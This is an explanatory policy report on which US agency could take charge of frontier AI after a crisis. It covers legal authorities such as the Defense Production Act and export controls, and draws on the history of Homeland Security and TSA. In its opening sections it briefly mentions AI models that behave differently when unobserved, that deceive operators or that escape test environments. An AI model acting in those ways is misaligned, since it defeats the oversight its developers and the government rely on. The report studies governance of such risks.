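# Which US government agency takes charge of frontier AI after a serious incident, and why it matters

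## What does it mean for an agency to own frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. No single federal agency is in charge of frontier AI, though several test the models, buy them or restrict their export. In other fields, a disaster has sometimes led Congress or the President to put a new lead agency in charge of a subject that had been divided among several. If that happens with frontier AI, the choice of agency will affect what officials test for, who reads the results and which failures the government treats as its responsibility.

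In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, uses a definition of frontier AI that requires a model to match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so an older model stops qualifying as better ones arrive. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, that encode what it has learned. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explained in June 2026 why this makes the Food and Drug Administration's way of vetting medicines a poor fit for AI. Scientists can test a drug's known formula, whereas a model's behavior changes with later training, the way people prompt it and the other systems it connects to.

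An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network. They might also check whether it still follows instructions when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. This second test concerns alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when unobserved. The most serious alignment failure is loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its developer or operator cannot direct or stop. A model can be very good at hacking and still follow every instruction, so an agency could measure hacking ability carefully and learn almost nothing about alignment.

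People in Washington say an agency "owns" a subject when it has lead responsibility for it. That takes legal authority, money, expertise, access to information and the power to stop something. Jurisdiction is weaker and means only that a law or presidential order lets an agency act on a subject. Many agencies can have jurisdiction over frontier AI without any of them owning it, and that is roughly the situation in December 2026.

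### The candidates

Two presidential directives from June 2026 assign tasks to most of the agencies likely to own frontier AI. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created the category "covered frontier model" for models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates for their advanced cyber capabilities. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, summarizes both directives.

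| Agency | Core mission | Task under the June 2026 directives |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Promotes American business and trade. Its standards laboratory, NIST, runs an AI testing center; its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses sensitive exports | Advises, through NIST, on cyber tests and on a voluntary framework for developers |
| Defense and the NSA | Defense runs the armed forces. The NSA, part of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects government codes | The NSA director decides which models are covered frontier models |
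| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies | Works with industry on the security of data centers and AI technology |
| Homeland Security and CISA | Homeland Security guards against threats inside the country. CISA, its cybersecurity agency, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Issues security directives to civilian agencies; helps design the tests and the framework |
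| Energy | Maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and funds the national laboratories | Works with industry on the security of data centers and AI technology |
| Treasury | Manages federal finances, enforces sanctions and watches over financial stability | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the tests and the framework |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protects consumers and competition | No task in the executive order |

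The Commerce Department's testing center has changed names twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce, and NIST now calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, but a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is a covered frontier model.

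### Six powers, several holders

An agency that fully owned frontier AI could demand information from developers, test their models, decide whether to classify or publish the results, stop a release, receive incident reports, and fund all this work. In practice, an agency can have some of these powers without the others.

The government has clearer legal authority to demand information from AI developers than to test their models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. That section lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", a power that President Obama delegated to the Commerce Department in 2012. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, told Commerce to make developers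 report on their training runs, on who possessed a model's weights and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that no part of the act neatly covers making developers hand over the model itself. Testing has therefore rested largely on consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with NIST that allowed it to test their major new models before and after release.

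Which agency is in charge also affects who sees the results of evaluations. The June order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and officials share the findings with developers "as appropriate". As Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, a company that stays out of the voluntary framework still cannot refuse to be assessed, and it may never learn the results. NIST works more openly, so outside researchers can check its evaluation work but not the classified assessments. NIST's center has published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, and is taking public comments until February 2027.

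The NSA can designate a model, but the order gives it no power to keep that model off the market. Section 3(c) bars reading the order's frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The bureau that could stop a model's public use was BIS, at Commerce, which used export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Expertise is also spread across agencies. According to the Department of Commerce, CAISI's original remit was to develop tests and run them with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

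Incident reporting is the responsibility least clearly assigned to any agency. The order sets up a voluntary clearinghouse, led by Treasury, for companies to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. It sets up no equivalent for cases where a model deceives its operator or escapes its test environment. CAISSI has published recommended practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, but they create no duty to report an incident to anyone.

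The order provided no funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the same office, reports that Defense requested about $30.4 billion for the same fiscal year for Defense Production Act work alone, mostly for purposes far from AI. A department that handles sums that large could absorb the cost of a testing program for which a standards laboratory would have to seek new funding.

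### Where the powers come from, and how they end

Agencies draw these powers from statutes, appropriations, presidential orders and voluntary agreements, and each can vanish in its own way.

Either party can end a voluntary agreement, and a President can revoke a presidential order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An appropriation usually lasts a year, but sometimes Congress passes only a shorter stopgap. In September 2026 Trump signed one that holds most programs at the previous year's funding level until December 11, GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An agency that receives a new AI duty during a stopgap generally has to pay for it with money meant for something else.

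Statute is the most durable of these foundations, since undoing it takes both houses of Congress and normally the President's signature. But Congress often includes an expiry date, and the authority then lapses unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and reports lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Since then, Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions. The deadline moved from January 30, 2026 to September 30, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the stopgap, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move it to December 11. If Congress misses that date, most of the act will expire. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, by the Congressional Research Service, lists the few provisions that do not expire,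 which include the power to approve voluntary agreements among companies but not the power to demand information under Section 705.

### The laws that could reach a frontier model

Bullock and colleagues' short answer is that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. They review eleven groups of authorities, of which five matter most. Congress wrote most of the eleven for other purposes.

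The Defense Production Act has three titles still in force. Title I lets the President make companies put government contracts ahead of other work and allocate scarce materials. In theory, an administration could allocate advanced chips only to developers that met its safety conditions. Bullock and colleagues call that unprecedentedly aggressive and point out that no President has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators, rather than to hold a product back. Title III covers subsidies and purchases. Title VII includes sections 705 and 708. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they act under an agreement that the President has approved. Rival laboratories could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities or even to agree on a pace for larger training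 runs.

Commentators disagree about how much the act allows. Bullock and colleagues found the main public objections to Biden's reporting rule legally dubious, but conceded that the rule's open-ended, peacetime use of section 705 was unusual. Ball and Frazier see Title VII as a set of miscellaneous administrative provisions that cannot support a vetting regime. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about requiring reports and the second is about vetting models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act so that the military could use Anthropic's products more freely, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. In September Trump cited the act as proof that the government could already handle an AI emergency, though experts told Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool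 Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models.

Export controls are quicker. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations, and its rules define "export" broadly enough to include showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It can also impose a license requirement immediately, without writing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering certain chips bound for China and Russia. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the June order's promise of no licensing does not mention export controls, which makes a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. The controls are weakest against models whose weights anyone can download, because the rules generally exempt published software. In the 1990s, courts also struck down limits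 on publishing encryption code as violations of free speech. Bullock and colleagues think weights may be easier to restrict than code, since no human can read them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency investigate or block transactions involving foreign countries or nationals. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the act exempts "informational materials", which may or may not include model weights. The act is better suited to stopping a foreign buyer of American computing power than to dealing with an American laboratory whose own model has gone wrong. An older emergency provision, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, might conceivably allow a President to close data centers, though no President has ever used it.

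Courts let the President attach conditions to government purchases if the conditions are reasonably related to economy and efficiency, so a presidential order could require every AI contractor to submit its models for review. A company could avoid this requirement by giving up federal business. The government can also end that business itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the military's use of its models. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Arms Control Association described that label as essentially a bar on federal contracts. Anthropic took the dispute to court.

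The FTC handles consumer protection. Section 5 of its founding act lets it sue over unfair or deceptive practices, including those that have not yet caused harm but are likely to. Section 6(b) lets it demand confidential business information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing. Its settlements in past data cases have imposed outside audits, and several made companies delete models built on unlawfully collected data. These powers are respectable on paper, but the commission has no tradition of work on weapons or national security, and in 2024 Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that it wanted to take up such work.

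CISA has a narrower power that would matter in the first days of a crisis. Ball and Frazier explain that a finding that a "significant incident" has occurred or is imminent releases money from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which pays for help with threat hunting and repairs. The money goes to the people under attack and gives CISA no authority over the model or its developer.

### Why committees care

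Each department answers to particular congressional committees, which write its governing laws, call its officials to hearings and closely guard their jurisdiction. If frontier AI testing moved from NIST to the NSA, the main oversight would pass from the House Science and Senate Commerce committees to the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which do much of their work behind closed doors. Members who had spent years learning the subject would lose control of it. A House Science Committee text from June 2026 (H.R. 9363) illustrates how committees protect their jurisdiction. It invites the Secretary of Commerce to study whether the testing center should move to another agency within the department or become a separate agency there, and both options would keep it under Commerce.

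Committees can also narrow a power that other people are counting on. The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over the Defense Production Act. In April 2026 the House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under the bill, a President facing a runaway model would need a formal declaration before using those powers. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

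Outside groups learn to choose among committees too. A 2015 law that also expires on December 11 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that they were asking Congress to do this in the annual defense bill, which the Armed Services committees write.

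## How do crises move responsibility from one agency to another?

Responsibility seldom moves between agencies in ordinary times, because agencies, the industries they deal with and congressional committees all defend the existing division of work. Political scientists' theories of how a disaster weakens this resistance fit together as a sequence. The disaster draws attention to a problem, and someone presents an existing proposal as the solution. A new description of the problem then makes a different institution seem the obvious one to handle it, and the President, Congress and the agencies bargain over the new structure. The creation of the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 followed this sequence closely.

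### From disaster to bargain

The process starts with a focusing event, a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. The political scientist Birkland used the term in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate a field, but that the effect depends on who already works in it. Environmental groups and oil companies are already organized against each other when an oil spill happens, while the people who work on earthquakes are mostly engineers and seismologists.

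A disaster creates pressure to act but doesn't determine the response, which is often a proposal that already existed. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems and proposals develop separately. Officials, researchers and lobbyists keep favorite solutions ready for years, and a "policy window" opens when a problem and a favorable political moment coincide. For example, in February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks, the Hart-Rudman Commission on national security recommended a National Homeland Security Agency. Representative Mac Thornberry turned the idea into a bill that March, and Congress held hearings and then dropped it. According to the Department of Homeland Security's history, the bill Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a month after the attacks used similar language.

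The third step comes from *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They observed that a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can control a subject for decades, as long as everyone accepts the same description of it. If the description changes, other institutions can claim the subject, and policy may change abruptly after years of stability. Baumgartner and Jones call the institution that makes the decisions a "venue".

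Before 2001, more than 40 agencies did work that officials later called homeland security. The Coast Guard belonged to the Transportation Department and the Customs Service to the Treasury, which made reasonable sense because the Coast Guard kept shipping safe and Customs collected tariffs. In a televised address, President Bush (2002) presented both agencies as misplaced, since Transportation mainly looked after roads, rails and airways and the Treasury mainly handled fiscal policy. The arrangements looked wrong once he described the border chiefly as a defense against terrorists.

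Political scientist Terry Moe was pessimistic about the last step, the bargaining over a new agency's design. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", he wrote in a 1989 essay, as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes. Opponents who cannot stop a new agency still help write its rules, and can use them to weaken it. Its supporters add restrictions too, because they expect to lose power one day. In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart found the same problem in national security, where political bargaining handicapped the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council from the start. Officials in rival departments had the expertise, staying power and motive to sabotage newcomers.

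### Why the White House resisted, then reversed

On September 20, 2001, President George W. Bush, who did not want a new department, announced a White House Office of Homeland Security under Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania. An executive order created it on October 8. Maltzman and Adams (2003), in *The Department of Homeland Security*, see the choice of a White House office as an attempt to keep control away from Congress, which is what Moe's work would predict. By tradition, a President's personal advisers do not testify before congressional committees. The budget director, Mitch Daniels, argued that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would be running the war on terrorism.

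Tom Ridge, who led the White House Office of Homeland Security, saw the President several times a day but could not give orders to an agency or control its budget. By late January 2002, agencies were resisting his plans to merge the border services. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how the Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting Ridge. An aide to the Defense Secretary explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

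Congress responded with its power over spending. Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, added $15 billion to the President's requests, half for the military and half for emergency aid to New York. After Ridge declined to testify before a House subcommittee, the White House's own appropriations came under threat. In May the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee cut $400 million from the request for the new Transportation Security Administration.

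By then the White House had changed its position. A group that included Daniels and Ridge had begun drafting a plan for a department on April 23. As late as May 30, Ridge said publicly that he would not support such a reorganization, according to American City & County's *Bush Raises The Ante*. Bush proposed the department a week later.

Maltzman and Adams think the President gave up on the office because it could not work without legal authority or the cooperation of Congress. Many commentators at the time preferred a partisan explanation, since Democrats had proposed a department first and congressional elections were due in November. Maltzman and Adams doubt that bad publicity worried the White House much, because Bush's approval rating had stayed between 74 and 82 percent throughout the dispute. But Bush could still have lost a vote in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Now Comes Hard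 Part for Congress* reported that Lieberman's bill had already cleared a Senate committee and was gaining support in the House. The office's weakness and the risk of losing a vote both gave Bush reason to accept a department, and the record does not show which mattered more.

Bush had accepted a department, but he fought over its terms. The White House bill exempted parts of it from the Freedom of Information Act and made some of its employees easier to dismiss. The House passed an amended version in July by 295 votes to 132. In the Senate, Democrats objected to the loss of labor rights, and Republicans used the delay against them in the campaign. The Democrats gave way after heavy election losses. The Senate passed a compromise by 90 votes to 9 on November 19, and Bush signed it six days later. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the President "largely obtained what he wanted".

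### How the department got so big

The department opened on January 24, 2003 and took over most of its component agencies on March 1. It combined 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service and the previously independent Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Los Angeles Times' *Cabinet Agency for Homeland Security Wins Senate OK* gives an expected staff of more than 170,000, and later accounts range from 180,000 to nearly 250,000.

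*The President's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security* (Scardaville, 2002), published the day after Bush's announcement, noted that the plan went far beyond both the earlier Hart-Rudman recommendation and the bills already in Congress. Light, in *The Homeland Security Hash* (2007), describes how five White House aides developed the plan in secret, with instructions to consider everything. They discussed moving the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration into the department. One of them, Richard Falkenrath, telephoned a friend to ask which national laboratory might suit the department, and ended the call once the friend suggested Livermore. The aides forgot to include a policy planning staff or a chief intelligence officer, and the department had neither until 2005.

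The official reason for merging so much was coordination. Bush (2002), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation*, wrote that more than 100 government entities had homeland security duties and that none had them as its primary mission. A single department would have clear lines of responsibility and remove duplicate work in Washington, which would free money for officers in the field.

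Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), agree that Bush did not want to lose a major legislative battle, but argue that the size of the Department of Homeland Security also served domestic goals unrelated to terrorism. Many of its agencies had older duties, which the paper calls legacy mandates, such as preventing oil spills or enforcing fishing rules. An agency that is given new security work without new money has to take staff and equipment away from these duties. A President who dislikes environmental regulation can therefore reduce it without openly attacking it.

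Cohen and colleagues base this on the White House's behavior. It pushed for the largest possible department even though some of its aides warned that the merger carried security risks. Legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the agencies' older duties would suffer. The President promised that the reorganization would cost nothing extra, while his staff considered adding even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cohen and colleagues find these choices hard to explain unless the White House wanted to affect the older duties. They leave it to historians to determine how far anyone consciously planned this.

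The Coast Guard, which moved into the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, is the best test of how such a move affects an agency's other work. In the two years before the attacks, it spent an average of 62 percent of its operating hours on missions outside homeland security. Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that hours spent on protecting the marine environment then fell by 64 percent, on marine safety by 43 percent, and on fisheries and other living resources by a third. Spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. A House committee had expected problems and voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

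The dates weaken the case somewhat, because those falls in hours compare the year from April 2002 to March 2003 with the reporting period before it, and the Coast Guard joined the department only in March 2003. The attacks and the port patrols that followed must explain most of the drop. Cuéllar accepts that the drop began before the move but argues that the merger made it permanent. The Coast Guard later reported slight increases in some of its older work. The Heritage Foundation's *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard for Success* also noted that the service was short of money before September 2001, and opposed setting its traditional duties apart because its crews need to switch between missions.

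Budget figures for the whole department are also hard to interpret. Cuéllar cites the department's own numbers, which show the share of resources for missions other than homeland security falling from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. Light, writing a year later, counted only 65 percent of the budget as properly homeland security, leaving 35 percent for everything else. The gap is too wide to be a real change in one year, so the figures depend heavily on how officials label work such as a patrol or a rescue.

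The older duties did decline, but the evidence that the White House intended this is circumstantial. Its aides chose a nuclear laboratory in one phone call, so they may not have considered the effects on fisheries carefully either. Light also attributes the refusal of extra money to Congress, whereas Cohen and colleagues attribute it to the President's pledge. The method is older than this case and can also help domestic programs. *‘Securing’ the Nation* (Cuéllar 2009) shows how officials used the vagueness of the word "security" to build support for social welfare and regulation at the Federal Security Agency, founded in 1939. Franklin Roosevelt moved the Public Health Service there from the Treasury, where health was a low priority.

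The argument that merging agencies improves coordination is also weak. Five years after the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security, the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Strengthening Homeland Security* called the national effort "anything but unified", because the larger agencies still mostly set their own agendas. The merged agencies brought 22 personnel offices and 19 financial systems with them. The department had no authority to collect its own intelligence and relied on the FBI and the CIA, which were not part of the merger. Its officials also had to testify before 70 committees and subcommittees in a single year, since few in Congress would give up jurisdiction to match the new structure.

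FEMA's failure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 did the most damage to the department's reputation. According to Light, three years of cuts to free money for counterterrorism had severely reduced the natural disaster budget. A 2008 study, summarized by Thomas A. Birkland of the Scholars Strategy Network, attributed the failure more to the national shift toward homeland security than to the division of powers between Washington and the states. But Light credited the department with better border security and thought it was too early to call the merger a failure.

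### Why a coordinator is cheaper

Many crises do not move responsibility from one agency to another. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and later attacked two American embassies in Africa and the destroyer USS Cole. Perrow (2006) argues in *The Disaster after 9/11* that these attacks did not change a defense strategy built around hostile states and their missiles. The attacks were also not enough to get the Hart-Rudman proposal through Congress.

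When a President has to act, appointing a coordinator is usually the easiest response. Perrow describes three options that the political scientist Charles Wise identified for homeland security.

| Option | What it takes | What the person in charge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator under a presidential order | The President's signature and a small staff | Persuade agencies, with as much force as the President's support provides |
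| Coordinator under a statute | An act of Congress; agencies stay where they are | Persuade agencies from a permanent office, with Congress holding more influence |
| New department | An act of Congress, then years of merging staff and systems | Direct the agencies and shift resources among them |

The first option doesn't take staff from any agency or jurisdiction from any committee, so few people have a reason to fight it. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) points out that a department also needs interest groups that expect to benefit from it. The difficulties continue after the vote. Skinner, the acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, cited an estimate by congressional auditors that even simpler reorganizations take five to seven years.

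Perrow thinks Ridge's original office, with about fifty professionals, was the most promising of the three. The main problem before the attacks was that agencies did not share information, and a determined coordinator could have made them do so without moving anyone. That required a President willing to overrule the FBI and the budget office on the coordinator's behalf, and Ridge complained of having to clear everything with the White House chief of staff. Relying on a coordinator is therefore less easy than it looks, because the President must later argue repeatedly with Cabinet members or the office will achieve little. Bush's plan kept a White House coordinator alongside the department because so many relevant agencies remained outside it.

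Congress again chose a coordinator in 2004, when it created the Director of National Intelligence above the existing spy agencies. A Hoover Institution essay written ten years after the September 11 attacks called this the most sweeping intelligence reorganization since 1947. But Perrow found that powerful interests in the Pentagon and Congress had largely thwarted the reorganization.

A coordinator can also be a step toward a new agency. After the Soviet Union launched its second Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower made James Killian, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a special assistant with wide control over space policy. Within a year, the White House proposed a full space agency, NASA. In both cases, Maltzman and Adams see the President taking charge alone in an emergency and Congress later insisting on a share of the control.

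### Five things to check in other cases

The history of Homeland Security suggests what to look for when a crisis puts an agency's responsibilities in doubt.

1. How officials describe the harm. Had Washington treated the attacks mainly as an intelligence failure, it would have had little reason to move the Coast Guard. The description that wins tells Congress which agencies belong together, and it also decides which of their duties look like distractions.

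2. Who has staff ready. The Coast Guard took on new security duties within days of the attacks because it already had boats and crews. An agency that does the work during the emergency has a strong claim to keep it, whatever the organization chart looked like before.

3. Whether a draft bill exists. Lieberman could introduce one within a month because Thornberry and the Hart-Rudman Commission had done the groundwork. Even the White House aides who wanted a much larger department started from the Senate's list of agencies.

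4. Who gets the blame, and who defends them. On the day Bush announced the department, an FBI agent was due to tell the Senate how superiors had blocked an investigation before the attacks. The FBI nevertheless stayed in the Justice Department. The Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had a long record of mismanagement, ceased to exist, and the new department divided up its work. Blame seems to cost an agency most when it has few friends.

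5. What the President can do alone. Bush could create an office, appoint Ridge and set up a council of Cabinet members with a signature, but only Congress could create a department. The existing agencies knew this, which made it easier for them to ignore Ridge while they waited to see whether Congress would act.

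## What happened to aviation security after 9/11?

In November 2001, Congress moved responsibility for aviation security from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) within the Transportation Department. In March 2003, TSA moved to the new Department of Homeland Security. The FAA kept responsibility for air safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) continued to investigate accidents. Aviation safety and security have therefore been in separate departments for more than twenty years.

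### Contract screeners and ignored tests

In 1973, after a series of hijackings, the FAA began requiring airlines to screen passengers and their carry-on bags. Most airlines hired security companies, which paid screeners poorly. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, found that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged more than 125 percent a year. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while workers at a fast-food restaurant there started at $7.

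FAA agents tested the checkpoints by carrying standard objects such as guns on their bodies or in their bags. Screeners missed 13 percent of these objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. From 1997 the FAA treated test results as "sensitive security information", which officials can withhold from the public without classifying it. GAO had to put the newer figures in a separate restricted report, but it could still describe a flaw in how the FAA measured progress. The FAA combined its results for standard objects with those for simulated bombs, which are harder to spot. In 1999 it ran more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones, so it reported an improvement that had not happened.

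The FAA also had a covert "Red Team" of four to eight agents, set up in 1990 in response to the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Under rules meant to be fair to the airlines, the agency's ordinary inspectors placed fake bombs in uncluttered bags, where an X-ray operator could easily see them. The Red Team hid its fake bombs among other belongings, as a terrorist might. At Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed the device in all 31 suitcases the team sent through.

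Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the Red Team, later alleged that managers had suppressed such findings to protect the airlines. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, which made the charge plausible. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and found gross mismanagement but no deliberate cover-up. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, sent the results to the President. FAA headquarters wrote to airlines about their failures but did not routinely copy those letters to the local offices that were supposed to check for improvement. The Red Team kept reporting high failure rates, and the screening companies showed no lasting improvement.

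### How Congress chose an owner

Before the attacks, GAO had surveyed airlines, airports, screening companies and terrorism experts about who should do the screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony delivered ten days after the attacks, set out four options. Congress could leave screening with the airlines under stricter rules, give it to airports, or create a federal agency or a federal corporation to do it. Most respondents expected performance and accountability to improve under the federal government. Some thought a professional workforce was possible whoever was in charge of screening.

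The Senate and the House disagreed about who should take over aviation security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*. On October 11 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make screeners federal employees under the Attorney General, which would have made screening part of law enforcement. On November 1 the House passed a bill, backed by President Bush, that kept security in the Transportation Department under a new agency and allowed contractors to continue screening. Supporters of federal screeners argued that contractors had failed for years and that only federal officers would restore public confidence. Opponents expected a federal bureaucracy to be just as ineffective, cost more, and have more trouble firing poor performers. The FAA estimated that a federal workforce would need 28,000 people and about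 $1.8 billion a year.

The compromise combined the agency from the House bill with the federal workforce from the Senate bill. The House approved it on November 16 by 410 votes to 9, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 444*, and Bush signed it three days later. The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) gave TSA three months to take over civil aviation security from the FAA. Within a year, federal employees had to replace contract screeners at all but five airports, which kept contractors as a pilot program. Three years after the law took effect, other airports could choose to return to contractors.

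The act also divided responsibility for security and safety. If the FAA warns that a security measure could make an aircraft less airworthy, TSA may not go ahead with it unless the Secretary of Transportation approves. TSA must also give "great weight" to the NTSB's views when a measure could affect safety. When TSA moved to Homeland Security, responsibility for security and safety was split between two departments.

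### Covert tests under the new owner

Test results were already kept secret before TSA existed, but Congress widened that secrecy. The 2001 act transferred the FAA's power to withhold security information to TSA. One ground for using the power had been harm to passengers in air transportation, and the act deleted the word "air" so that the ground covered other kinds of transportation too.

TSA runs covert tests of its own screeners. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), an internal watchdog that reports to both Congress and the Secretary, runs separate ones. In *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), John Roth, the inspector general at the time, counted eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

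The best-known test result was leaked in June 2015, when ABC News, citing officials briefed on the tests, reported that testers posing as passengers had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a metal detector went off, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN. CNN's account, carried in CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, said the tests took place at dozens of airports, but The Washington Times (2015) later reported that there were eight airports. It also reported that TSA's acting head had lost the job because of the June disclosure, and that the inspector general blamed the failures on a mixture of technology, procedures and human error.

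The official report appeared in September 2015 without the number. In testimony that November, Roth (2015) said that TSA had classified the validated results, any analysis of trends and any specific weakness as Secret, and he defended this as justified. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told a House subcommittee that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results, so the findings surprised nobody at TSA. Those who did not know about the problem before the leak were mostly passengers and members of Congress.

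Officials released even less about the next round of tests. The public summary by DHS OIG (2017) listed weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but withheld the content of its eight recommendations. A source told ABC News that the result was poor but better than in 2015. International Airport Review repeated that source's estimate of a failure rate around 80 percent. If that estimate and the 2015 figure are both right, screeners went from stopping about one test item in twenty to about one in five.

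Having the watchdog in the same department as the agency it tested also created problems for the tests. DHS OIG (2009) found that TSA had compromised an earlier round of covert testing and that TSA officials had made no effort to report it. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, a message sent over an internal TSA network warned that the testers were traveling as a couple, described the woman's false identity card and said they had altered their boarding passes. A TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general.

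The most extreme case of secrecy began in July 2025, when Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Covert testers then found a weakness serious enough for the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, to send Noem an urgent letter on August 26. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, citing internal correspondence, reported that in September the department limited a key finding, which it had classified as Top Secret, to 13 people across the government. They included three members of Congress and seven department employees, but nobody from TSA's leadership. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the limit so that the auditors could discuss repairs with TSA, which had to make them. By March 2026 he had received no formal response to the audit, although Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had carried out every recommendation.

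Accounts of how much TSA knew do not fully agree. In a letter published in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, Senator Tammy Duckworth reminded TSA's acting head of her testimony that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. That fits with the CBS account only if the version she read left out the restricted finding, or if she could read the finding but not discuss it with the auditors. The department disputes the claims about the shoes-on policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, has kept the policy and said at a House hearing in November 2026 that it had never put travelers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*).

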